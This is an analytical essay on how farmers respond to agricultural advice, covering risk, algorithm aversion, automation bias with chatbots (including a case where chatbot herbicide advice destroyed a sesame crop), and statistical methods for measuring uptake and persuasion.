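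A farmer who ignored the ministry's advice therefore avoided a loss. But if she responded by using no fertiliser at all, she also missed the dose that would have been profitable.

### A good bet that a farmer can't afford to lose

Even advice that raises profits on average can be wrong for a poor family. Suppose a family needs $300 a year to eat and keep the farm running. The rains are good in four years out of five. Fertiliser costs $80 and adds $180 to the value of a good harvest, but adds nothing in a drought.

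| | Income in a good year | Income in a bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fertiliser | $500 | $320 | $464 |
| With fertiliser | $600 | $240 | $528 |

Fertiliser raises a family's average income by $64 a year. But in a bad year, which has a one-in-five chance of happening, it leaves them $60 short, and they may have to sell the ox that ploughs their field. If selling the ox costs them more than $320 in later income, they are better off on average refusing the fertiliser, because a one-in-five chance of losing $320 cancels out the $64 gain. Over ten years, the chance of at least one bad year is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

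A quarter of the dose would cost $20 and leave the family with exactly $300 in a bad year. For this family, using only part of the recommended dose is sensible.

This kind of risk seems to affect what farmers do. Suri describes research by Dercon and Christiaensen, who found that the possibility of a very poor harvest could explain why farmers in Ethiopia used so little fertiliser. The offer of insurance also led some farmers in Telangana to plant more land.

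A farmer may also be willing to take the risk but have no cash when she needs it. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson ran the Savings and Fertilizer Initiative, which let Kenyan farmers commit to buying fertiliser ahead of time. Suri reports that offering it at harvest instead of at planting raised adoption by 17%, about as much as halving the price of fertiliser would have, probably because farmers have money just after the harvest and have spent it by planting time. A farmer who gets advice by text at planting time may therefore agree with it but no longer be able to afford to follow it.

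### What experienced farmers overlook

Farmers can be wrong to reject advice, even when they have long experience. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (*Learning Through Noticing*, 2014) studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods and tie them to lines in shallow water. These farmers had an average of 18 years' experience. Almost all of them could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

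The researchers then ran trials on 117 of the farmers' own plots. The farmers' usual spacing was close to the best, but their pod size was not. In one version of the trial, the researchers sorted each farmer's usual pods into small, medium and large. Switching from his average size to his best would have raised the typical farmer's income by an estimated 7%. In another version, which tested a wider range of sizes, the estimate was 38%. These estimates are rough because Hanna and colleagues calculated them from the trial harvests and did not measure later income.

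They argue that paying attention takes effort, so people attend only to what they think might matter. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that pod size matters, that he would gain $100 if it does, and that keeping track of it would be $5 worth of trouble. The expected gain is only $2, so he doesn't bother. But he then never sees the evidence that would change his mind, and he can go on making the same mistake for 18 years.

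The farmers helped with the trials and saw all the measurements, but hardly changed their pod sizes afterwards. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave each of them a short table of results from his own plot and talked him through it. Hanna and colleagues think the table worked by making farmers notice pod size. It may also have worked as ordinary advice, because it highlighted the size that had earned the most.

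Farmers can easily reject or misunderstand advice about something they have never noticed. "Plant pods of 150 grams" means little to someone who has never weighed a pod. The crowded fertiliser cards in Bangladesh may have caused similar confusion. In such cases a clearer explanation could change a farmer's decision, but it could not do so for a farmer whose land gains nothing from hybrid seed.

### Distrust of machines

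Farmers can also reject advice because of who gives it. This is often sensible, as with the shopkeepers in Gujarat who earned commission on the pesticides they recommended. A more puzzling kind of distrust is algorithm aversion, which means preferring human advice to equally good or better advice from an algorithm.

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In their experiments, people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and those of a human, either themselves or another participant. The algorithm was more accurate on average, but people who had seen it make mistakes became less likely to choose it. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

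In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that this paper's finding is narrower than the general distrust of algorithms that many later writers have cited it to prove. Participants in the control groups chose the algorithm more often than the human.

Logg and colleagues ran their own experiments, in which people got the same advice under different labels. In one, 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Half of them read that the estimate came from other people, and half that it came from an algorithm. Both labels were true, because the algorithm simply averaged other people's guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

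weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and changed to 152 after seeing advice of 163 would score 9/20, or 45%. Participants averaged 45% when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The label had a similar effect when participants predicted the popularity of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected the opposite.

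The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than someone else's. It was also weaker among experts. National security professionals who forecast for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Earlier studies had found that people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes, where there is no outside standard for who is right.

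Most of the conditions that weaken trust in algorithms apply to farmers. They are experienced, and they weigh the advice against their own judgment of land they know well. They are also likely to see an algorithm fail, or appear to fail, because good advice can still end in a bad harvest if the weather turns. It is reasonable for them to lose some confidence after a failure, especially if they know little else about the algorithm's record, but it is a mistake to stop using it because of an error they would forgive in a human adviser.

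### German farmers and an AI adviser

Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, a survey of a representative sample of 250 German crop farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungus. Most valued an AI tool as much as a human adviser only if it performed 11–30% better. If the two performed equally well, the AI had to be 21–56% cheaper.

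*Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, an earlier conference paper on the same survey, describes the design. In autumn 2024, each farmer compared a human adviser with an AI tool three times and used a slider to show what he would pay. The survey gave each adviser a past success rate of 85%, 90% or 95% and described them as otherwise identical, including in the data they needed and the waiting time. A success meant that the recommended spraying left the farmer better off than his usual practice. Farmers also rated statements about AI, including 16 that measured how anxious it made them. More anxious farmers valued the AI less at any given success rate.

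The 11–30% range is less reliable than it looks, because most of it lies beyond any choice that farmers faced. The biggest advantage the AI could have was 95% against 85%, which is 10 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms. Anything above that must come from extending the trend in the farmers' answers. Oddly, the range also implies that many of these farmers would prefer a human adviser who succeeds 90% of the time to an AI that is never wrong, because the AI would be only 11% better.

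The choices were also hypothetical, since no farmer paid for advice or sprayed a field because of it. A farmer who moves a slider towards the human adviser may be expressing a general dislike of AI, and might choose differently if the AI could save him several hundred euros. He might also be even more cautious with a real crop at stake.

The survey can't show that these farmers were irrational, though Massfeller and colleagues call algorithm aversion a cognitive bias. Most of them had had good or excellent experiences with their human adviser over the previous five years, and rather bad ones with older, non-AI decision tools. They knew the AI's success rate only from the survey, and may not have believed it. The success rate also didn't include the size of the losses. A tool that helps in 19 seasons out of 20 and ruins the crop in the other could be worse than an adviser who helps in 17 and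 does little harm in the rest.

The researchers also suggest that farmers may worry about damaging a long relationship with an adviser, or about a tool that ignores what is special about their land. Previous studies found that farmers would rather add algorithmic advice to human advice than replace one with the other. The survey had farmers choose between the two, so its results may overstate their hostility to AI.

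### Using AI without trusting it

Many American farmers say they use AI regularly but don't trust it. Iowa Farm Bureau's *Artificial intelligence gaining ground in ag* (2026) reports on a survey published that year, *Mapping Farm Adoption and Attitudes Toward AI*, by MorganMyers, a public relations agency for the farm industry. Of the 166 farmers and ranchers surveyed, 48% used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly, according to Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields*. Only 24% said they fully or somewhat trusted AI's recommendations for their business, and 45% were uncomfortable letting it influence real decisions.

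The figure for weekly use may be too high. According to MorganMyers' own summary, reprinted by Agri Marketing, 75% had used such tools and nearly half "of that group" did so weekly, which would be about 36% of everyone surveyed. Either way, a large share of regular users don't trust the advice. Even if everyone who trusted AI used it weekly, half of the weekly users would not trust it if the higher figure is right, and a third if the lower one is. With only 166 respondents, chance alone could move each percentage by 6 or 7 points.

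Other surveys found much less use. Burnette (2026), in *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low*, reports that 23% of North American farmers use generative AI for farm tasks. *Farmers Are Using AI* (AG Information Network of the West, 2026) describes a survey by the farm software company Bushel in which about 14% said they used AI and another 11% weren't sure. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. A farmer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email might say yes to one survey and no to another.

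The kind of task also helps explain how farmers can use machine advice widely but trust it little. In the MorganMyers survey, the most common use was personal research and drafting, at 49%, where a mistake does little harm and is often easy to spot. Crop planning and planting decisions came next, at 40%. Even there, a farmer can ask for ideas and check them before acting.

Suppose a chatbot's suggestions are right 70% of the time. Following a right one earns a farmer $50, and following a wrong one costs her $200. If she follows them all, she loses an average of $25 per suggestion (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200). If $5 of checking per suggestion lets her reject all the wrong ones, she gains an average of $30 (0.7 × 50 − 5). She is then right to use the chatbot but check each suggestion before following it. This works only where she can check the answer in time, which is much easier for the name of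 a weed than for the right date to spray. Some farmers may also check less as they get used to a tool.

When asked what would make them trust AI more, 62% of the farmers chose results from real farms, 30% chose being able to override its suggestions, and 27% chose openness about its data sources. But for digital tools in general, other barriers may matter more than distrust. In *Farmer perspectives on digital agriculture in the US Midwest*, a survey with 247 responses, the most common barrier was high cost compared with the expected benefit, at 31%, followed by small farm size and equipment that didn't work together.

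## Why do people follow bad advice?

Wu, a 67-year-old farmer from Chuzhou in eastern China's Anhui province, started using a chatbot in 2025. At first he only half believed its advice on when to spray and fertilise, but the answers seemed sound, and after about a year he did whatever it recommended without checking. On 10 July 2026, he asked about his sesame and got a complete plan for killing weeds and insects by drone. The day after he sprayed, the sesame seedlings were dying faster than the weeds.

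*安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account. The plan named two herbicides, haloxyfop, which kills grasses but spares broad-leaved crops such as sesame, and fomesafen, which kills broad-leaved plants. Farmers use fomesafen on soybeans, which tolerate it. On some other crops they can aim it at the weeds, but technicians told reporters that spraying a whole field would kill the crop.

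The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* puts the loss at 150,000 yuan, or roughly $20,000. The field covered 150 mu, which is 10 hectares or 25 acres. Some reports, including the OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*, mistakenly give the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu, which makes the field six times too big. Nobody has publicly confirmed which chatbot Wu used, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*.

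Wu said that a single reminder to be careful would have saved his crop. A line of small print at the top of the chat did warn that AI answers could be wrong and needed checking, but he had never noticed it. Checking would have been easy. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) points out that Anhui has a public farming hotline and that technicians in each township visit fields. The chatbot might have helped too, since it correctly identified the fomesafen as the cause when Wu asked it afterwards what had gone wrong.

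### When a check is worth the trouble

Wu had good reason to trust the chatbot more after a year of good answers. A simple rule from probability theory, Laplace's rule of succession, gives an idea of how much more:

estimated chance of a bad answer = (bad answers so far + 1) / (all answers so far + 2)

The rule assumes that the user starts out considering every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Before the first answer, the estimated error rate is 1 in 2. After eight good answers and no bad ones it is 1 in 10, and after 50 it is 1 in 52.

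Suppose a check costs $10 in time and phone calls and always catches a mistake. The farmer should check if the chance of a bad answer times the loss it would cause is more than $10. With $100 at stake, the expected loss after 50 good answers is 100/52, or about $2, so he should skip the check. With $20,000 at stake, the expected loss is about $385, so he should check, and he would need almost 2,000 good answers in a row before skipping it made sense.

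A farmer can therefore be right about how reliable a chatbot is and still make an expensive mistake, because he uses a habit suited to small decisions when making a large one.

Wu may also have been wrong about how reliable the chatbot was. The questions he described to reporters were mostly about timing, and good answers about timing are weak evidence that it will be right about which herbicides kill sesame. If only two of a farmer's 50 good answers were about herbicides, and he counts only those, he would estimate a 1 in 4 chance of a bad herbicide answer. That is probably too pessimistic, since a chatbot that is good at one farming topic is more likely to be good at another. But counting all 50 gives 1 in 52, which is too optimistic because it treats all questions as alike.

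Some of the "good" answers may not have been good either. Wu had observed a year without an obvious disaster, but a farmer who fertilises a week too late loses only a little of his harvest and will probably never know it.

Chatbots make this mistake easy. A soil-test card only gives information about soil, but a chatbot answers questions about sowing dates and herbicides in the same window and tone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this versatility among the features that make overreliance harder to measure for language models than for older tools.

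### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Psychologists first studied it in settings such as aviation, where people missed problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice made clinicians 26% more likely to reach a wrong judgment. If 20 in 100 judgments would have been wrong anyway, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

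*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people do the same with chatbots. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

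People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors.

*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that, overall, participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 73% of the time and overruled them 20% of the time. Some of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the question wrong on their own, so the much smaller 15-point drop is a better measure of the harm.

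Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the problem. But their experiments measured which answers people gave, and a person who thought hard and found the chatbot convincing would give the same answer as one who didn't think at all.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

One cause of automation bias is that accepting an answer saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. People who liked AI also corrected fewer.

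Another reason is that chatbots argue well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then got advice on five of the questions and could change their answers. In the third of the four experiments, with 420 students, the last of these five questions was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advice on it was always wrong. Some students discussed the question with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer. Others saw only a one-line hint giving the same wrong answer. The conversation changed the minds of 42% of students, compared with 17% for the hint.

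A chatbot also gives wrong answers without the hesitation that might show that a human adviser is unsure. Written warnings are a weak substitute for that hesitation. Jones and colleagues told students that the chatbot might not always be correct and that they should think critically. This warning was clearer than the small print above Wu's chat, yet many students still followed the chatbot's advice. The warning may have led some to resist, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

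People are also easier to mislead when they have little knowledge to check an answer against. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a chatbot arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were right with 50% confidence, and 60% of those who were right with 90% confidence. Advice may even hide people's lack of knowledge by making them less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

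Expertise helps people resist bad advice, but a convincing source can still mislead experts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical texts. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it.

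The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. A physician who was already wavering may have been more easily convinced by the citation. But the result suggests that asking a chatbot for a source, though sensible, is not enough if the user can't tell whether the source fits the case.

Some of the laboratory evidence probably exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies with strong automation bias mostly used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also earned nothing for being right, but Wu was an experienced farmer with his own crop at stake.

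### Good advice for somebody else

The fomesafen advice was wrong for any sesame farmer who sprayed a whole field. More often, advice helps some people and harms others, and the user has to know which group she is in.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including farms, restaurants and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. In 2023, the researchers randomly gave half of the owners a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4. The other half got a training guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The AI adviser answered most questions with three to five suggestions, so the average owner received almost 24.

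On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenues and profits. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while the others may have done more than 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss, because its confidence interval in the working paper just includes zero.

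The two groups asked the adviser similar questions and got similar suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict each owner's group from their messages, and it did no better than guessing.

The weaker and stronger businesses made different changes. Among the weaker businesses, 39% of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and having the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses were more likely to describe something specific. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' summary in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

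The advice "Lower your prices" can be expensive to follow, even though it sounds harmless. A shopkeeper who buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each sale. If she cuts the price by 10%, she makes only 10, and has to sell twice as many to earn what she did before. Whether she can depends on her customers and competitors, and she has far more information about them than the chatbot does.

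Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at telling useful suggestions from harmful ones. The evidence fits that conclusion, but they did not measure judgment. They divided owners by past revenue and profit, and looked for explanations only after seeing the results. Owners of weaker businesses may have known which suggestions were best but lacked the money or space to carry them out. The owners also reported their own revenues and profits, though politeness seems unlikely to explain why only the weaker ones reported losses.

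If the researchers are right, a chatbot that gives many suggestions leaves much of the decision to the user. Having a choice did not protect the weaker owners. They could have ignored all 24 suggestions, and on average they would have been better off if they had.

### Learning from one harvest a year

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out quickly that it was wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations with some students and for the wrong answer in all four with others. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of the students who talked to the chatbot then followed its wrong advice on the last question:

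| | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

For students who got no feedback, whether the chatbot's record was perfect or terrible made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. These students had often rejected the chatbot's false claims in the earlier conversations, but they didn't trust it any less the next time.

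Students also trusted the chatbot without first seeing a year of good answers. In the fourth experiment, which used a newer model, GPT-5, the AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls only when people see mistakes.

Even clear feedback doesn't always stop people from following bad advice. In the first experiment, where the last question was one the students were unsure about, 61% accepted the chatbot's answer after learning that it had been wrong four times out of four. The researchers estimate that about 40% might have switched by chance, but the chatbot still had a lot of influence for an adviser the students rated as unreliable. PsyPost reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus together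 raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%, which means they still accepted most of them.

Farmers usually get much worse feedback than this. Suppose a chatbot's planting advice reduces a farmer's harvest by 10% every year, and the weather makes her harvest vary by about 30% from year to year. Averaged over *n* years, the random variation shrinks to 30/√*n* per cent. For the 10% loss to stand out, it should be at least twice the random variation, which takes 36 years. Even this assumes that she knows exactly what she would have harvested without the advice, which she doesn't because she followed it.

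The experiments compared immediate, unmistakable feedback with no feedback, so they don't show what happens in between. Jones and colleagues expect late or ambiguous feedback to make overreliance harder to correct. The arithmetic supports this, as does the case of the Indonesian seaweed farmers, who kept using the wrong pod size for years.

Wu's mistake was unusual in that he saw the damage within a day and had little doubt about the cause. He is unlikely to spray fomesafen on sesame again. Advice that costs a little every year is harder to recognize as bad and could cost more in the end.

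### When following is reasonable anyway

An adviser that is sometimes wrong can still be worth following. With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of cases. A physician who had copied CORA every time would have given up more right answers for wrong ones, which is the dangerous kind of mistake, but would have made fewer mistakes overall.

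The same is true of Shaw and Nave's experiment. If access to a chatbot raises accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot is right and lowers it by 15 when the chatbot is wrong, people gain on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time (15/40). The researchers chose how often their chatbot was wrong, and ordinary chatbots do much better than that on most such questions.

Jones and colleagues also gave people good reason to defer. In the first three experiments, the questions were so hard that students working alone did about as well as someone tossing a coin, and the chatbot was wrong only because the researchers had told it to be. It was sensible for a student to assume that a leading AI model knew more physics than she did. That stopped being sensible once she learned that the model had been wrong four times in a row, because by Laplace's rule the chance of another wrong answer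 was then 5 in 6.

By the same rule, one bad answer after 50 good ones raises Wu's estimate of the chance that the next answer is bad from 1 in 52 to 2 in 53, or about 4%. With $100 at stake, the expected loss is still under $4, so even after his disaster he could reasonably go on asking the chatbot when to fertilise without checking every answer.

This defence applies when following an adviser helps on average and a mistake loses about as much as a good answer gains. It doesn't cover the Kenyan owners who did worse with the adviser than without it, or Wu's decision to spray. If each of his 50 good answers had been worth $50, he would have gained $2,500 in a year and lost $20,000 in a day. If he had phoned someone about the herbicides before spraying, he would probably have kept both the gains and the sesame.

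## How should uptake be measured?

A service that counted how many users acted on its advice would have recorded Wu's ruined sesame field as a success, because he did exactly what the chatbot recommended. Other measures of uptake mislead in other ways, because a message has to pass through several stages before it helps anyone, and measuring each stage requires different data.

### From a sent message to a better harvest

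| Stage | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Did the message reach her phone? | Delivery reports from the phone network |
| Opening | Did she read or hear it? | Call or app logs, or a survey for ordinary texts |
| Understanding | Does she know what it recommended? | Questions that don't suggest the answer |
| Action | What did she then do? | Purchase records, field visits or satellite images |
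| Matching action | Was that what the message recommended? | A record of the exact advice she got |
| Caused action | Would she have done it anyway? | A randomly chosen group that got no advice |
| Benefit | Did it leave her better off? | Harvests, costs and prices for both groups |

In the East African trials, 54–92% of farmers remembered getting texts, the share who knew what lime was for rose by 8 percentage points, and the share who followed the advice rose by about 2 points. The first figure is a plain share and the other two are differences from a control group, so they don't show one group of farmers shrinking at each stage. For example, a farmer who already knew about lime and read every text counts toward the first figure but not the second.

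Even the action stage depends on choices the researchers make. In the 2016 trial by IPA and PxD, one coupon let farmers choose between 10 kg of lime and a bar of soap, so that farmers short of cash could still show an interest in lime. This is a good test of whether a farmer wants lime, but not of whether she would pay for it. In One Acre Fund's trials, only 60–76% of the farmers who got texts signed up for that season's supplies, and the rest could not order lime from the organisation. Fabregas and colleagues counted them as not buying any, which probably makes the effect look slightly too small.

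The trial did not measure whether farmers benefited, because farmers' own reports of their harvests are noisy, and cutting and weighing part of each field is too expensive in a trial of that size. If harvests typically differ from the average by 40%, researchers need about 25,000 farmers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 1% gain.

Ratings of trust can't replace any of these stages. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

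### What a 6-point difference can hide

Suppose a service advises farmers to plant early. In a randomised trial, 80% of the farmers who get the advice plant early, compared with 74% of those who don't get it. Agreement with the advice is 80%, but its influence is the difference between the two groups, which is 6 percentage points.

There are four kinds of farmer in this trial. Some would plant early anyway, some do so only because of the advice, and some never will. A few may do the opposite of what they hear, perhaps because they distrust the sender, and plant early only if nobody tells them to. Researchers can't tell which kind any one farmer is, because they see her either with the advice or without it. They can't even work out how many there are of each kind. All three columns below fit the results of the trial exactly:

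| | Nobody does the opposite | 10% do | 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would plant early anyway | 74% | 64% | 54% |
| Persuaded by the advice | 6% | 16% | 26% |
| Never plant early | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Do the opposite | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The trial shows only that the advice persuaded 6 more farmers in every hundred than it put off. To go further, researchers have to assume something about the farmers it put off. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, use the assumption of "no backlash", which means that there are none. The first column is then the right one, and two more figures follow from it:

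persuasion rate = persuaded / (persuaded + never) = 6 / 26 = 23%

reverse persuasion rate = persuaded / (persuaded + anyway) = 6 / 80 = 7.5%

So the advice changed the minds of 23% of the farmers who would otherwise have planted late. But of all the farmers who got the advice and planted early, only 7.5% did so because of it. A provider could truthfully publish 80%, 23%, 7.5% or 6 points, and most readers would not realise that these figures measure different things.

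Without the assumption of no backlash, the persuasion rate could be anything from 23% to 100%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) makes the general point that the simple calculation gives only a lower bound without this assumption. The assumption is fairly safe for a reminder to buy lime but plainly false for a monsoon forecast, which should lead some farmers to plant more and others to plant less. Researchers can look for backlash by checking whether the advice had a negative effect in some group, such as farmers who distrust the sender, but finding no such group doesn't prove that nobody reacted against it.

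Services that have no randomised control group often compare users with non-users. Jun and Lee show that the difference is an upper limit on the service's influence if the advice puts nobody off acting and users would have been at least as likely as non-users to act, with or without the advice. For example, if 80% of users and 74% of non-users plant early, the service's influence is between 0 and 6 percentage points. Jun and Lee applied this reasoning to televised election debates, comparing voters surveyed before and after a debate. The debates raised the share of voters whose eventual vote matched their survey answer by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the persuasion rate was at most about 3%.

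### Allowing for people who never saw the advice

The 6 points are an intention-to-treat effect, so they include farmers who never opened the advice. To estimate the effect on those who did, researchers divide by the difference in exposure:

effect of reading = effect of sending / (share of the advised group who read it − share of the control group who read it)

Suppose the advised and control groups differ by 6 points. If 60% of the advised group read the message and nobody in the control group did, the effect of reading is 6 / 0.6, or 10 points. If 10% of the control group also saw it because neighbours passed it on, the effect is 6 / 0.5, or 12 points.

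This method works only if sending the message affects what farmers do solely by getting them to read it, and if it doesn't deter anyone who would otherwise have read the advice. The second condition usually holds. The first fails if farmers in the advised group ignore the text but hear about it from a neighbour and act on it. Even when the method works, the result describes only farmers who read the advice because the service sent it. Farmers who never open messages might respond quite differently if someone read one out to them.

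The calculation also requires a reliable estimate of how many farmers read the message. A 2-point effect, like that of the East African texts, becomes 2.2 points if 92% of farmers read the message and 3.7 if only 54% did.

Researchers can get a wrong answer when they scale for exposure and calculate a persuasion rate at the same time. A common formula divides the effect of reading by the share of the control group who did not act. With a 10-point effect, that gives 10 / 26, or 38%. If only 20% had read the message, however, the effect of reading would be 30 points and the persuasion rate would be 30 / 26, or 115%, which is impossible. The mistake is to assume that the farmers who read the message would otherwise have behaved like the average farmer in the control group. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the formula does not generally give the persuasion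 rate of any actual group of people.

They recommend reporting a range for the persuasion rate instead. If there is no backlash, the lower end here is 23%, no matter how many people read the message. If 90% of the advised group read it and nobody in the control group did, the upper end is 62%, because the 10% who missed it might all have planted early if they had read it. If only 60% of the advised group read it, the upper end is 100%.

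### How far people move towards the advice

Much farming advice is about amounts, so a farmer can follow it partly. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which was used in Logg and colleagues' experiments and is calculated as (final − initial) / (advice − initial). A farmer who planned to use 100 kg of fertiliser, got advice to use 160 and applied 130 scores (130 − 100) / (160 − 100), or 0.5. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she followed it exactly.

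Measuring uptake requires knowing what a person planned to do before seeing the advice, because her final choice alone reveals little. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a person may end up close to a model's prediction because she moved a long way toward it or because she was close to it from the start.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way to the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If people combine their own estimate and the advice in the statistically best way, this fraction, the weight of advice, shows how precise they think the advice is compared with their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 means they consider the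 two equally precise, and a weight of 0.37 means they consider the advice a bit more than half as precise (0.37 / 0.63).

The formula breaks down in several situations:

| Planned | Advised | Applied | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 kg | 160 kg | 160 kg | 0 / 0 | She agreed from the start, so there is no score |
| 158 kg | 160 kg | 170 kg | 6 | The advice was so close to her plan that a small change gives a huge score |
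| 100 kg | 160 kg | 190 kg | 1.5 | She went past the advice |
| 100 kg | 160 kg | 80 kg | −0.33 | She moved away from it |

Researchers often leave out cases where a person's first answer already matches the advice. In the experiment in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, 2.3% of first answers happened to match and had to be excluded. Losing so few hardly matters in a guessing game, but an advice service with good local knowledge might confirm the plans of half its farmers, who would then have no score.

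Averages can also hide differences between farmers. If half the farmers copy the advice and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone went halfway. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits this objection to Soll and Larrick. The difference matters for a service because the farmers who ignored the advice may need a different message, while those who went halfway may just be short of cash.

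The score also depends on how far the advice is from the farmer's original plan. A farmer who planned to use 100 kg and goes to 110 after advice to use 120 scores 0.5. If she goes to 130 after advice to use 240, she scores only 0.21, although she changed her plan three times as much. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews earlier experiments, which all found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. A service that recommends big changes will therefore tend to score worse than one that recommends small changes, even if farmers trust both equally.

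One alternative is to fit a regression to many decisions at once. Rebholz (2023) proposes a model that predicts people's final judgments from their initial judgments and the advice, and lets the weight on the advice vary between people and between questions. The model doesn't divide by the gap between plan and advice in each case, so a farmer whose plan was only 2 kg away from the advice can't distort the result.

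Neither method replaces a control group, because farmers may change their dose between planning and planting for other reasons, such as cheaper fertiliser. If similar farmers who got no advice also planned 100 kg but applied 110, the advice accounts for only 20 of the 30 kg that the advised farmers added, and its weight is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

### Does it matter what the advice is?

Comparing advice with no advice leaves out something important, which is what would have happened if the service had recommended something else. Dependence on content is how much the chance of an action changes when people get a different recommendation:

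dependence on content = share who choose A when the advice is A − share who choose A when the advice is B

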